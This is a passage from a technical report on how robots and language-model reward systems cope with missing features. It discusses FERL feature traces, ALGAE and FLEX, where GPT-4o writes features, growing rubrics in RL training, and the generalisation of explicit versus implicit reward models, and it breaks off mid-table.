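Here $u$ is her push, written as a list of $k$ joint forces, and $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. If she pushed about as efficiently as possible, the difference between $u$ and $u^*$ is small and $\hat\beta$ is large. If a much smaller push would have changed the features as much, she was probably trying to change something other than those features.

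The woman's push in the coffee example moved the cup 45 cm away from her and 5 cm down. Suppose for simplicity that force is proportional to movement and that the distance to the laptop stays the same. The squared size of her push is then $45^2 + 5^2 = 2{,}050$. A push of 5 cm straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, with a squared size of 25, so the difference is 2,025. If she had wanted the cup lower and had pushed it 5 cm down and 1 cm sideways, the difference would have been 1, and the estimate of $\beta$ would have been 2,025 times as high.

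The robot still needs to know what value of $\hat\beta$ is too low. Bobu and colleagues told twelve people to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle, and recorded single corrections. They then calculated $\hat\beta$ as if the robot had only some of these features. It was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting, and close to zero when it did not. Even when the robot lacked that feature, the pushes changed its other features enough to mislead a learner that assumes every push is meant to correct a feature it has.

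From these recordings, the robot gets the probability that its features explain a new push. The learning rule becomes

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi(\text{after}) - \Phi(\text{before})\big)$$

where $p$ is roughly that probability, adjusted for how well the change in features fits each explanation. At $p = 1$, this is the ordinary rule that taught the coffee robot to carry cups lower. At $p = 0$, the robot learns nothing from the push. At $p = 0.1$, the push still moves the weight on height in the wrong direction, but only a tenth as far.

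### Does learning less help?

Bobu and colleagues compared the two rules in a study with six women and six men aged 18 to 30, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant used both rules, in random order, without knowing how they worked. In two of the four tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The participants first saw the path they were supposed to teach, so the experimenters knew what the robot should have learned.

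The main measure was regret, here the difference between the feature totals of the correct path and those of the robot's actual path. When the feature was missing, the cautious rule had significantly lower regret ($p = 0.001$). When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference, so the caution had no measurable cost. The participants also reported significantly less unintended learning with the cautious rule, such as having to undo their own corrections. They did not report significant differences in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This makes sense, since a robot without a feature for the angle of the cup can't learn to hold it upright under either rule. (The 2020 paper reports a study with the same participant numbers and statistics, so this is apparently one study and not two.)

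### What a low β cannot tell the robot

Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation is that a robot can lack the right feature and still explain the input fairly well, in which case it treats the mismatch as slight noise. This problem gets worse as the candidate set becomes more expressive. The experiments used only a few features, so they don't show how well the check would work for a neural network. The only remedy Bobu and colleagues suggest is more input, and more varied input, so that no single wrong hypothesis can explain all of it.

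The check also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. Someone who lowers a cup gradually looks unreliable to a robot that expects her to drop it straight to the table, and someone with a weak grip might too. In either case, the robot could ask for a new feature when it instead needs a better model of how people move.

The check also fails when the robot scores the person's options equally. Cup positions A and B, for example, score the same under every setting of the weights, so even ten choices of B in a row leave the robot's estimate of $\beta$ unchanged. The estimate does work when the person's behaviour looks bad by the robot's standards, as an inefficient push does.

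Even when the check works, the robot still needs the missing feature to do what she wants.

### Showing the robot a feature

One way to get the missing feature is deep inverse reinforcement learning (deep IRL), which trains a neural network on demonstrations of the whole task, using everything the robot senses. However, a demonstration mixes all of a person's wishes together, so the network has to learn what matters and how much from the same data. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) propose asking the person for the missing feature separately.

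When $\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for "feature traces", in which the person moves the arm from a place where the property is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person starts with the cup above the laptop and moves it away until comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in several directions and from several heights. The woman with the coffee could start with the cup at her chest and move it outwards.

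She doesn't have to put a number on anything. The robot only assumes that the feature falls along each trace:

$$\varphi(s_0) \ge \varphi(s_1) \ge \dots \ge \varphi(s_n)$$

Every pair of states in a trace is therefore a comparison. A trace with 31 states contains $31 \times 30 / 2 = 465$ comparisons, and ten such traces contain 4,650. These comparisons are far from independent, since they all come from ten movements of an arm, but producing them takes the person very little effort.

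A neural network then learns $\varphi$ from the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model with the feature in place of the reward. This model allows for some noise, so a trace that briefly goes the wrong way does not ruin the result. The ordering alone would let the feature's values fall from 10 to 5 in one trace and from 3 to 0 in another. Training therefore also sets a target probability of one half for each pair of starting points and each pair of end points, which pushes the network to give all starting points the same value and all end points the same value. A person who can't start where the property is strongest can say roughly how strong it is at the starting point.

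Once the network has learned the feature, the robot adds it to its list with a weight of zero. It then uses the push it couldn't explain earlier to update the weights. For the coffee robot, the 45 cm it previously couldn't register would now count as a large change in a feature, and the new weight would adjust accordingly.

### How well ten traces generalise

Bobu and colleagues first had an expert (someone who knew how the algorithm worked) teach six features on the real arm. These included the distance from the table, whether the cup was upright, and closeness to a person, which mattered more in front of the person than to the side. They tested each feature on 10,000 states sampled from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace.

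In a longer 2022 account of the method, Bobu and colleagues report that four traces were enough for the table and laptop features to perform well. Most of the learned features closely matched the true ones, but the hardest, which penalised passing over or between two objects, matched only in general shape. In one test, the laptop was in a position that did not appear in the training traces, so a network that had only learned about one patch of the table would have done badly. The features that involve a person were not tested in the same way with the person in a new position.

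They then compared FERL with deep IRL on tasks where one feature was missing. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and one known feature, and no weight to a third. Deep IRL also received the known features, and the experimenters chose its demonstrations to be as informative as possible. FERL learned from up to ten traces, and deep IRL from up to ten demonstrations. Deep IRL had more data because demonstrations averaged 61 states, while traces averaged 39 according to the first paper and 31 according to the second.

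FERL learned a reward closer to the true one than deep IRL did at every amount of data. FERL's error fell steadily as the number of traces grew, while deep IRL's did not fall consistently and depended heavily on which demonstrations it was given. When the robot planned paths for 100 new pairs of starting points and goals, the paths from FERL's reward scored significantly better under the true reward.

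This is good evidence that asking about one feature at a time saves data, but the two methods did not receive the same kind of help. A person giving ten traces shows the robot which property is missing, while a robot given ten demonstrations has to work that out. The true reward was also a weighted sum of features, as FERL assumes. With many more demonstrations, deep IRL might have matched FERL, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, though this would have meant more work for the person.

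### Novices with a mouse

The next study tested whether people who don't know the algorithm can teach features too. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the twelve participants used a mouse to drag a simulated arm instead of moving the real one. All of them had a technical background, and eleven were men. After practising on one feature, they gave ten traces for each of three others: distance from the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person.

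The features that participants taught were much better than an untrained network and did not differ significantly from features that experts had taught in the same simulator ($p = 0.096$). With so few participants, there could still be a real difference. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found them hard to make with a mouse.

Bobu and colleagues then used these features to learn rewards, starting in some cases with one feature missing and in others with no features. The comparison gave deep IRL an advantage, because it had expert demonstrations from the real arm. Experts also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that FERL used to set its weights, so the novices taught only the features.

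| Who taught the features | Arm | Features the robot started with | FERL compared with deep IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Real | All but one | Closer to the true reward |
| Experts | Real | None | Closer overall, with little advantage on the simplest task |
| Novices | Simulated | All but one | Closer to the true reward |
| Novices | Simulated | None | No reliable advantage |

The last row matters most for an ordinary user who wants to teach a robot from scratch. One noisy feature among good ones still helped, but a reward built entirely from noisy features did no better than deep IRL. Bobu and colleagues expect better results with a physical arm. This is plausible given the complaints about the mouse, but the study could not test it.

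### When the importance of a feature changes

A person may care about a feature only in some circumstances. For example, a robot's distance from a stove matters more when the stove is hot, although the person's general concern for safety hasn't changed. In 2025, Bobu and co-workers proposed calibrated features for such cases. Their method uses comparisons designed to isolate the effect of context, so it learns how context changes a feature's importance separately from how the person weighs safety against other goals. The robot can then reuse what it learned in other tasks.

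If a woman minds a cup near her only when the coffee is hot, a robot that can measure the temperature might learn her preference from a few well-chosen comparisons, but a robot that can't is still missing a variable the preference depends on.

A robot can also choose questions that reveal which of its features matter. In the case of the laptop on the high shelf, it could ask the person to choose between two positions at the same height but at different distances from the laptop. Her answer then depends only on the distance, so one such question can resolve an ambiguity that remained after a hundred similar demonstrations.

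Researchers were still developing queries of this kind for underspecified features in October 2026. The approach addresses underdetermination, but it assumes a candidate set of features. If a robot lacks a feature for distance from the woman's body, every candidate predicts the same answer about positions A and B, so the robot has no reason to ask her about them. A rule that picks the most informative question would rank this one last, even though her answer would expose the missing feature.

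### Who does the induction?

In FERL, the person does the part that the robot couldn't do. She works out which property of the situation bothers her and chooses movements in which this property changes steadily. From ten of these movements, the network has to infer the property's value at thousands of positions that nobody showed it. This is induction in Mitchell's sense, since it relies on assumptions about how the property behaves between and beyond the demonstrated movements.

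The designers also contributed by choosing which inputs to leave out, a judgement about what people's wishes are likely to depend on. The full description of the arm and the objects has 97 numbers, although the seven joint angles and the objects' positions determine the rest. Bobu and colleagues found that networks trained on all 97 often picked up accidental correlations. For example, a person who moves a cup away from a laptop also changes the arm's joint angles, and with ten traces a network can easily mistake one change for the other. The researchers cut the input to 36 numbers, and even then they had to train each feature on positions alone or orientations alone.

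FERL's small network could represent closeness to the laptop before anyone touched the arm, although this feature is new to a robot that can only reweight the height and angle of the cup. FERL therefore widens the limit from a short list of features to whatever the network can compute from the chosen inputs. The traces also give the robot evidence about what the concept applies to, which Fodor required of learning. It is thus more reasonable to say that the robot has learned a concept than if an engineer had given it a finished feature, even though someone else decided that the concept was needed.

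The person's own contribution is the least tested part. The experimenters told the participants which features to teach, so nobody had to work out what was bothering them. Someone who pushes a robot away may not know whether she minds the heat, the speed or the closeness. Bobu and colleagues also point out that she might not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. (In ALGAE and FLEX, a language model writes the missing feature.)

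If the person shows the robot the wrong feature, it may learn that feature very accurately. Bobu and colleagues suggest rerunning the confidence check with the new feature included, to see whether it explains what she did. This would detect a feature unrelated to her push, but not "distance from the chair" if she was sitting in the chair during every trace, because that feature would explain her push just as well.

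## Experiments in which a language model writes the missing feature

In FERL, the person has to know which property bothers her and find movements that show it. In two later systems, a language model instead suggests a feature and writes code that computes it from the robot's recorded state. Inverse reinforcement learning then sets the feature's weight, as it would if an engineer had supplied the feature.

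### ALGAE, step by step

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, call their method ALGAE. Suppose the coffee robot has its two features, height and distance from the laptop, and the woman demonstrates a path that keeps the cup well away from her. ALGAE would then go through these steps:

1. The robot fits weights for its two features to the demonstration.
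2. It plans the best path under those weights, which passes close to her.
3. It gives the language model GPT-4o both paths, labelled correct and incorrect, with a description of the task and the scene and a list of the features it already has. It asks for one new feature that explains the difference.
4. In a second query, it asks for code that computes the feature.
5. It adds the feature to its list, fits all the weights again and plans a new path.
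6. It compares the new path with the demonstration. If they are close enough it stops, and otherwise it returns to step 3.

The fit in step 1 helps to make the contrast informative. Under the Boltzmann choice model with $\beta = 1$, the slope of the demonstration's log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\ln P(\text{demo}\mid w) = \Phi(\text{demo}) - \mathbb{E}_w[\Phi]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w[\Phi]$ is the average of the feature totals over the paths that the model expects. At the best weights the slope is zero, so the expected paths match the demonstration on every feature the robot has. Any systematic difference that remains must involve something the features don't record. (The match is only approximate in practice, because ALGAE shows GPT-4o the robot's single best path and not an average.)

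The same property creates a problem for step 6. If the robot compared the two paths using its own features, they might look alike in the first round, when the important feature is still missing. In simulation, Peng and colleagues compare the paths in the true feature space, which includes the missing feature. A deployed robot would not have that space, because the method is meant to find it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ideally a person would judge whether the robot's behaviour is right.

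### Moving the goal and the objects

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on small grids and on a simulated seven-jointed arm carrying coffee. In each task the robot lacked one feature. After training, they moved either the goal or the relevant object. A score of 1 means the best possible path under the true reward and 0 means the worst. Each cell gives the score with a new goal, then with a moved object:

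| Missing feature | ALGAE | All features at once | Features and weights at once | Full state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove (grid) | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.49 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.54 |
| Lava (grid) | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.61 |
| Water (grid) | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.52 / 0.44 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
| Laptop (arm) | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.38 |
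| Table (arm) | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.39 / 0.34 |
| Cup upright (arm) | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.36 |
| Person (arm) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.38 / 0.38 |

The "full state" learner gets the raw state and no features. With so few demonstrations, it does about as well as choosing a path at random.

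The "all features at once" column gives results for a method in which GPT-4o lists every feature that might matter from the description, without seeing a demonstration, and reward learning then sets the weights. This method does much better than using the full state but worse than ALGAE. Peng and colleagues found that such prompting tends to produce many irrelevant features. The right feature may therefore often have been on the list, in which case ALGAE's advantage came largely from keeping the list short.

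The last row is the coffee robot's problem, and ALGAE has no clear advantage there. When the person moved, ALGAE scored 0.53, the same as GPT-4o scored by guessing both features and weights from the description. Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE beats the other methods on every feature, but their figures for this feature don't support that.

The prompts also reveal much about the possible features. For the arm, the prompt mentions the person and the laptop, gives the height of the table, and includes a question about how the robot's position and orientation might affect bringing coffee. These details cover the four features in the test. A program that tried the four in random order would find the right one in at most four rounds, provided it had a stopping rule that recognised success. GPT-4o still had to write working code, but it had few plausible features to choose from.

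Peng and colleagues also tried ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to hold a watering can at the right height above a plant pot, and the tests varied the pot's height. The room also contained an apple, a towel and a textbook. ALGAE beat the version in which GPT-4o guesses both features and weights by more here than in simulation, because GPT-4o tended to include the robot's position relative to every object in the room as features.

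### Editing the list from a spoken complaint

ALGAE can only add features, so a bad suggestion stays on the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which can also change and remove them. A person types a correction such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and GPT-4o performs three operations in order:

- **Add.** It judges whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it proposes one more and writes the code.
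- **Generalise.** It works out the purpose behind the correction and widens features to match. "Distance to the stove" might become "distance to heat sources".
- **Mask.** It goes through the features one at a time and removes any that the task doesn't need.

FLEX still sets the feature weights from demonstrations. The idea is that demonstrations are good at showing how much each feature matters, while words are good for identifying which features matter. Some corrections do both, such as "stay even further away from the laptop", but FLEX doesn't use the information about how much the feature matters.

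The first test used 9 × 9 grids, half of them kitchens and half landscapes with lava and swamp. Each scenario began with a list of features that was wrong in a particular way, so that fixing it took one, two or all three of the operations:

| Operations needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Mask a long list | One open-ended query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
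| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

In the last column, GPT-4o rewrites the whole list in one query, without separate operations. It did worst on the simplest task, adding one feature, and was almost perfect at adding and masking together. FLEX's operations were more reliable, but in 105 separate trials of each, adding went wrong 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and masking 3.8%.

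### Does construction beat selection?

In the masking baseline, GPT-4o writes a long list of features from a description of the scene, then uses the correction to delete the irrelevant ones. This seems to test directly whether a learner has to construct features or can just select them. The baseline matches or nearly matches FLEX when the robot only needs to add or mask a feature, and does clearly worse in every other case. This could be evidence that selection is not enough.

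However, GPT-4o wrote the long list too, so the experiment compares two ways of prompting the same model. A missing feature also doesn't easily explain the list's low score for "add and mask". In the kitchen, both that scenario and "add" should end with the same two features, distance to the goal and distance to the stove, so if the list contained them for one, it could have done so for the other. The difference between 0.95 and 0.43 suggests that GPT-4o wrote or pruned the list badly.

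The rows that involve generalising are a better test, because the right feature there covers several objects. However, the file describing each scene lists every object's properties, and FLEX may generalise only to one of those, so it does not have to invent the category. In the example kitchen, the stove is a heat source, metal, stationary and an appliance. The kettle is also a heat source, and the fridge is not. To get from "stove" to "heat source", GPT-4o has to pick one of the stove's four properties.

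The three objects in that kitchen have ten different labels in total, including their names. A short program could generate a distance feature for each label, and one of the ten would be "distance to heat sources". *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* does not report this baseline, so the table can't show that constructing the feature was necessary.

In that kitchen, the general feature doesn't even widen the set of reward functions. The example code averages the distances to all objects with a given property, so

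$$d_{\text{heat source}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{stove}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{kettle}}$$

A learner with separate features for the stove and the kettle can represent the same reward by giving them equal weights. Generalising adds an inductive bias that ties the two weights together, so a complaint about the stove also changes how the robot treats the kettle. It also extends to new objects. If somebody brings in a toaster and labels it a heat source, the robot will avoid it at once, whereas a learner with one feature per object would have no feature for it. This generalisation is useful, but it depends on the person who wrote the label.

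### A sequence of corrections

People who live with a robot would correct it many times, so the second test used sequences of five corrections to a simulated arm. In one sequence the arm carries coffee. The person mistakenly tells it to go near a bowl, then not to spill on the laptop, and then to ignore the bowl. In the fourth stage a phone lies on the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the person is satisfied, although the robot has no feature for the phone. In the fifth stage the laptop is gone, and a robot that only avoids laptops carries the coffee over the phone. FLEX then has to widen the laptop feature to electronics.

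In the fourth stage, as in the example of the woman who never leaves her chair, a robot with a wrong feature behaves well until two things that had occurred together are separated. Across sequences with coffee, a lit candle and a bowling ball, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. The experimenters designed the stages to make all three operations necessary, which favours FLEX, the only system that has all three.

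Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, then corrected the arm in their own words. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on doing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. Only the difference in understanding intent was significant when FLEX was compared with the masking baseline ($p = 0.031$). The participants watched a simulation because some of the other methods moved the arm erratically. Afterwards, the researchers combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

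As in the FERL studies, the experimenters chose the preferences and showed each participant the correct path. Most people also share these preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics and flames away from paper. According to its own paper, FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, and Peng and colleagues likewise write that ALGAE works only where the language model correctly predicts what the person wants. Both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. A better model would probably write better code, but it could still wrongly predict what an unusual person wants.

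### Scoring criteria as features

Developers of language models face the same problem with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. A second language model, the grader, decides whether the answer $a$ meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\varphi_k(a)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $\varphi_k(a)$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. This is the weighted sum from the start of the report with features written in English. Unlike in ALGAE, whoever writes a criterion usually writes its weight too, so no reward learning checks the suggestion.

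A fixed rubric, like the coffee robot, can miss a feature that matters. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion, worth nine points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Both get full marks because the rubric has no criterion that distinguishes them, which is also why cup positions A and B got equal scores.

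Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version, and turns the differences into new criteria with weights. Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some of which the rubric leaves out. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\ \text{unlisted}} |w_k|$$

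Here $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ are the training steps under the two rewards. The square root measures how sensitive the model's answers are to its parameters. If the unlisted criteria have weights 3 and −2, their absolute values sum to 5, and adding the first criterion to the rubric cuts the sum to 2. But adding a criterion lowers the sum only if people hold that criterion. Adding one of weight 4 that nobody holds would raise the sum from 5 to 9.

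### Fixed against growing rubrics

Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human-written rubrics, with and without the added criteria. They then scored both versions on new questions using only human-written criteria, which makes this a fair test of the added ones. The added criteria raised the score from 61.0 to 63.2 on general questions and from 39.2 to 41.5 on expert ones.

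On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. Correcting for answer length shrinks that gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, so much of it may have come from longer answers.

Rezaei and colleagues also tried a version that wrote new criteria from single answers by the original, untrained model, so the criteria did not depend on how the model changed during training. It scored 62.9 on general questions and 40.9 on expert ones, achieving most of the gain. Having more criteria therefore seems to matter more for meeting human criteria than adding them at the right moment. The comparisons did help on AlpacaEval, where the single-answer version reached only 48.1%.

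In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, another language model searches the web on each question and writes a permanent set of criteria. During training, this second model reads several answers along with the searches behind them and adds criteria for new strengths and faults. For example, it can add a criterion that penalises copying sources word for word to get a better citation score. The system drops any criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps those on which the scores differ most. Without the added criteria, average performance was up to two points lower, and the gap grew as training went on.

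A less encouraging result comes from Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, who compared fixed rubrics with growing ones on medical, writing and science questions. In this table the fixed rubrics are the model's own, written before training, and the scores are averages over five benchmarks:

| Model in training | Who adds criteria | Fixed rubric | Growing rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained copy of the same size | 52.90 | 53.19 |
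| Qwen3-14B | Untrained copy of the same size | 59.05 | 59.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | The model itself, trained to write criteria | 52.90 | 56.28 |
| Qwen3-14B | The model itself, trained to write criteria | 59.05 | 61.13 |

New criteria written by an untrained copy of the 8-billion-parameter model added almost nothing. With them, the model scored 39.53 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria from experts. It scored 42.25 when the much stronger GPT-4.1 wrote the new criteria, and 45.13 when it learned to write them itself.

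Guan and colleagues reward the model for writing criteria that distinguish between its current answers, agree with other proposed sets of criteria, and pass a check by a frozen copy of the original model. Human annotators found that 39% of the criteria in the final lists were invalid without the check, compared with 5% with it. Many of the invalid criteria produced without the check were factually wrong. On one medical benchmark, the model trained without the check did worse than it had before training.

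The annotators also counted how many criteria were valid, distinct from one another and absent from the original rubric. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 118 of the final 157 criteria (75%) met all three conditions, down from 89% after the first pass through the training data.

How well a criterion separates answers is a weak guide to whether people value what it measures. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a different system with a similar name, rewards a rubric for the standard deviation of the scores it gives. For a single criterion, this is highest at 0.5, when half the answers meet it, and "contains a semicolon" could reach that as easily as "warns about the side effects". The system therefore also rewards similarity to rubrics written beforehand, which keeps new criteria sensible but discourages unusual ones. One variant drops this second reward and uses no outside supervision,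 so only the model's existing tendencies keep its criteria from being arbitrary. Ding and colleagues report that this variant still improves the model.

Newer papers mostly try to improve how the model and the rubric develop together. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), for example, compares its method with three others of this kind and with fixed rubrics. On one measure of the final response alone, its method scored 78.2, compared with 77.6 for the closest alternative.

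### A larger set, or a hidden one

When ALGAE adds "distance from the person", the reward learner gains a new feature and its candidate set grows.

But one can also count GPT-4o as part of the learner. The combined system could already write any feature that a short program can compute from the state, so the range of features it could express did not grow, as Fodor would have predicted. On this view, GPT-4o contains an unwritten set of candidate features, learned from human text, and is much more likely to propose some than others. The robot will probably find a feature within a few rounds if GPT-4o proposes it one time in five, but a feature proposed one time in a million is effectively outside the set.

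Both descriptions are accurate, but it is more useful to ask how much the choice depended on the person's behaviour rather than on GPT-4o's priors.

In the robot experiments, most of the evidence suggests that the language model relied on expectations it already had. The missing features were commonplace, the prompts named the relevant objects, and both papers acknowledge that the method fails when preferences are unusual. The evidence from rubrics is more mixed. GPT-4.1 wrote more useful criteria than a small model did before training, which is consistent with a stronger model having inherited a better set. But training the small model to write criteria helped more than using GPT-4.1 to write them, so inheritance from a stronger author can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues also replaced the GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, as both author and grader.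 Training still gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. They did not test a fixed rubric by the same author, so this doesn't show how much the added criteria contributed. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, the grader was a separate model with 120 billion parameters, so the small model was not learning entirely from itself.

### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could test what the evidence contributes by choosing a preference the language model is unlikely to guess. For example, the woman might want the cup never to cross the line between her laptop and her phone. The robot can compute whether the cup crosses that line from positions it already records.

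The researchers would first give the model only the description of the scene and ask it for 10,000 features. If it never proposes the line, the line's probability is very likely below about 3 in 10,000. They would then add a few demonstrations and ask again. If the model now proposes the line one time in ten, the demonstrations have made it over 300 times as likely, which in Rule and Piantadosi's terms means they supplied at least eight bits of the concept. If the model still doesn't propose the line, it was relying on what people usually want.

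Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first would replace the names of the objects with "object 1" and "object 2". If the model then fails on ordinary preferences too, it had been relying on the words "coffee" and "laptop" more than on the movements. The second would test selection directly by freezing the 10,000 suggestions, fitting a reward with each one to the demonstrations, and keeping the one that predicts best. If this does as well in new scenes as fresh proposals do, selection from a hidden list was enough to explain the result.

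A similar test would work for rubrics. Researchers could collect every criterion that one training run produced and start a second run with all of them. If the second run does as well as the first, adding the criteria gradually made no difference. They could also ask the same model to write an equally long list before it sees any answers. If that list works equally well, seeing the answers made no difference either.

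### What the code can read

Neither result would change which quantities the robot records. Peng and colleagues' prompt for Spot limits the feature to what the robot can compute from the positions of the plant, the robot and its arm, and the rotation of its gripper, "and no other information". So a robot that can't sense temperature still can't tell hot coffee from cold. GPT-4o may write a feature that treats coffee as hot, since it usually is, but that feature will treat every cup of coffee as hot.

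With a spoken correction such as "careful, this one's hot", the woman can supply information that no camera recorded, but only about that cup. FLEX's reward depends only on the feature values, and the prompt includes a warning to GPT-4o that the learner will have no access to the correction. When the next cup arrives, the robot has no sensor reading to show whether it is hot too.

With the web search in *DR Tulu*, a criterion can include a fact that is in neither the question nor the answer, such as the result of a recent trial. Using fixed rubrics, Shao and colleagues got an average score of 56.7 with criteria based on a search and 55.6 with criteria that the language model wrote from memory. But they had to connect the search engine themselves.

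## Tests of neural reward models on unseen preferences and criteria

ALGAE and the rubric systems have written lists of features, which anyone can check for gaps. Most reward models for text have no such list. Each is a language model with a slightly modified output, and it scores an answer using thousands of unlabelled internal numbers.

Without a fixed list of criteria, no designer has to think of "warns about side effects" in advance, but the model may still not reward what people care about in cases unlike its training data. Researchers test this with new prompts, answers from new sources, new weightings of familiar criteria, or criteria that played no part in training. Most published tests use new prompts and new sources of answers.

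### Where the features come from

A language model turns the text it reads into a list of numbers, called its hidden representation. It normally uses them to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An explicit reward model, the usual kind, replaces this last step with a layer of weights $u$ and scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the hidden representation of the prompt and answer together. Developers train it with the pairwise preference loss, $-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $y^+$ is the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by three points, and 3.05 when it trails by three. Each training step pushes the scores apart with a strength of $g = \sigma(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+))$, which is 0.5, 0.05 and 0.95 in these three cases. The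 model therefore learns mostly from pairs that it gets wrong or finds close.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out what such a step does to an answer that nobody compared. If the hidden representations stay fixed, its score changes by

$$\Delta r(\text{new}) = \eta\, g\; h(\text{new}) \cdot \big(h(\text{chosen}) - h(\text{rejected})\big)$$

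where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose for illustration that there are only two hidden numbers, one for agreement and one for formality. The chosen answer "Yes, I agree" is at $(1, 0)$ and the rejected answer "No, I don't" is at $(-1, 0)$, so the difference is $(2, 0)$. The answer "Absolutely, count me in", at $(0.9, -0.5)$, then gains $1.8\,\eta g$, although it shares no word with the chosen answer.

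The comparison carries over to the new answer because the model had already learned similar representations for the two ways of agreeing during pretraining, when it was trained to predict text. If pretraining had given two answers identical representations, no setting of $u$ could separate them, as with cups A and B. In their experiments, Razin and colleagues let training change the hidden representations too, which loosens this limit, and the results still matched the simplified theory's predictions.

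### Two ways to read out a score

A language model can also serve as a reward model without a new layer. Its implicit reward is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. An answer scores well if training has made it more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF, trains a language model through this reward. Razin and colleagues built explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and the same loss, so that only the way of reading out the score differed.

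In their first experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with some statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed, which were always the chosen ones, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than chance.

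An implicit reward depends on the exact tokens in an answer. When a new answer has a different token from the chosen answer in a place where either would fit, a training step tends to lower the new answer's reward. For the same reason, it tends to raise the reward of reworded versions of the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and fixed hidden representations, an implicit reward model is exactly 50% accurate on pairs of tokens that were not in its training data, however good its representations are.

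Their second experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and ordinary preference data. These are average accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
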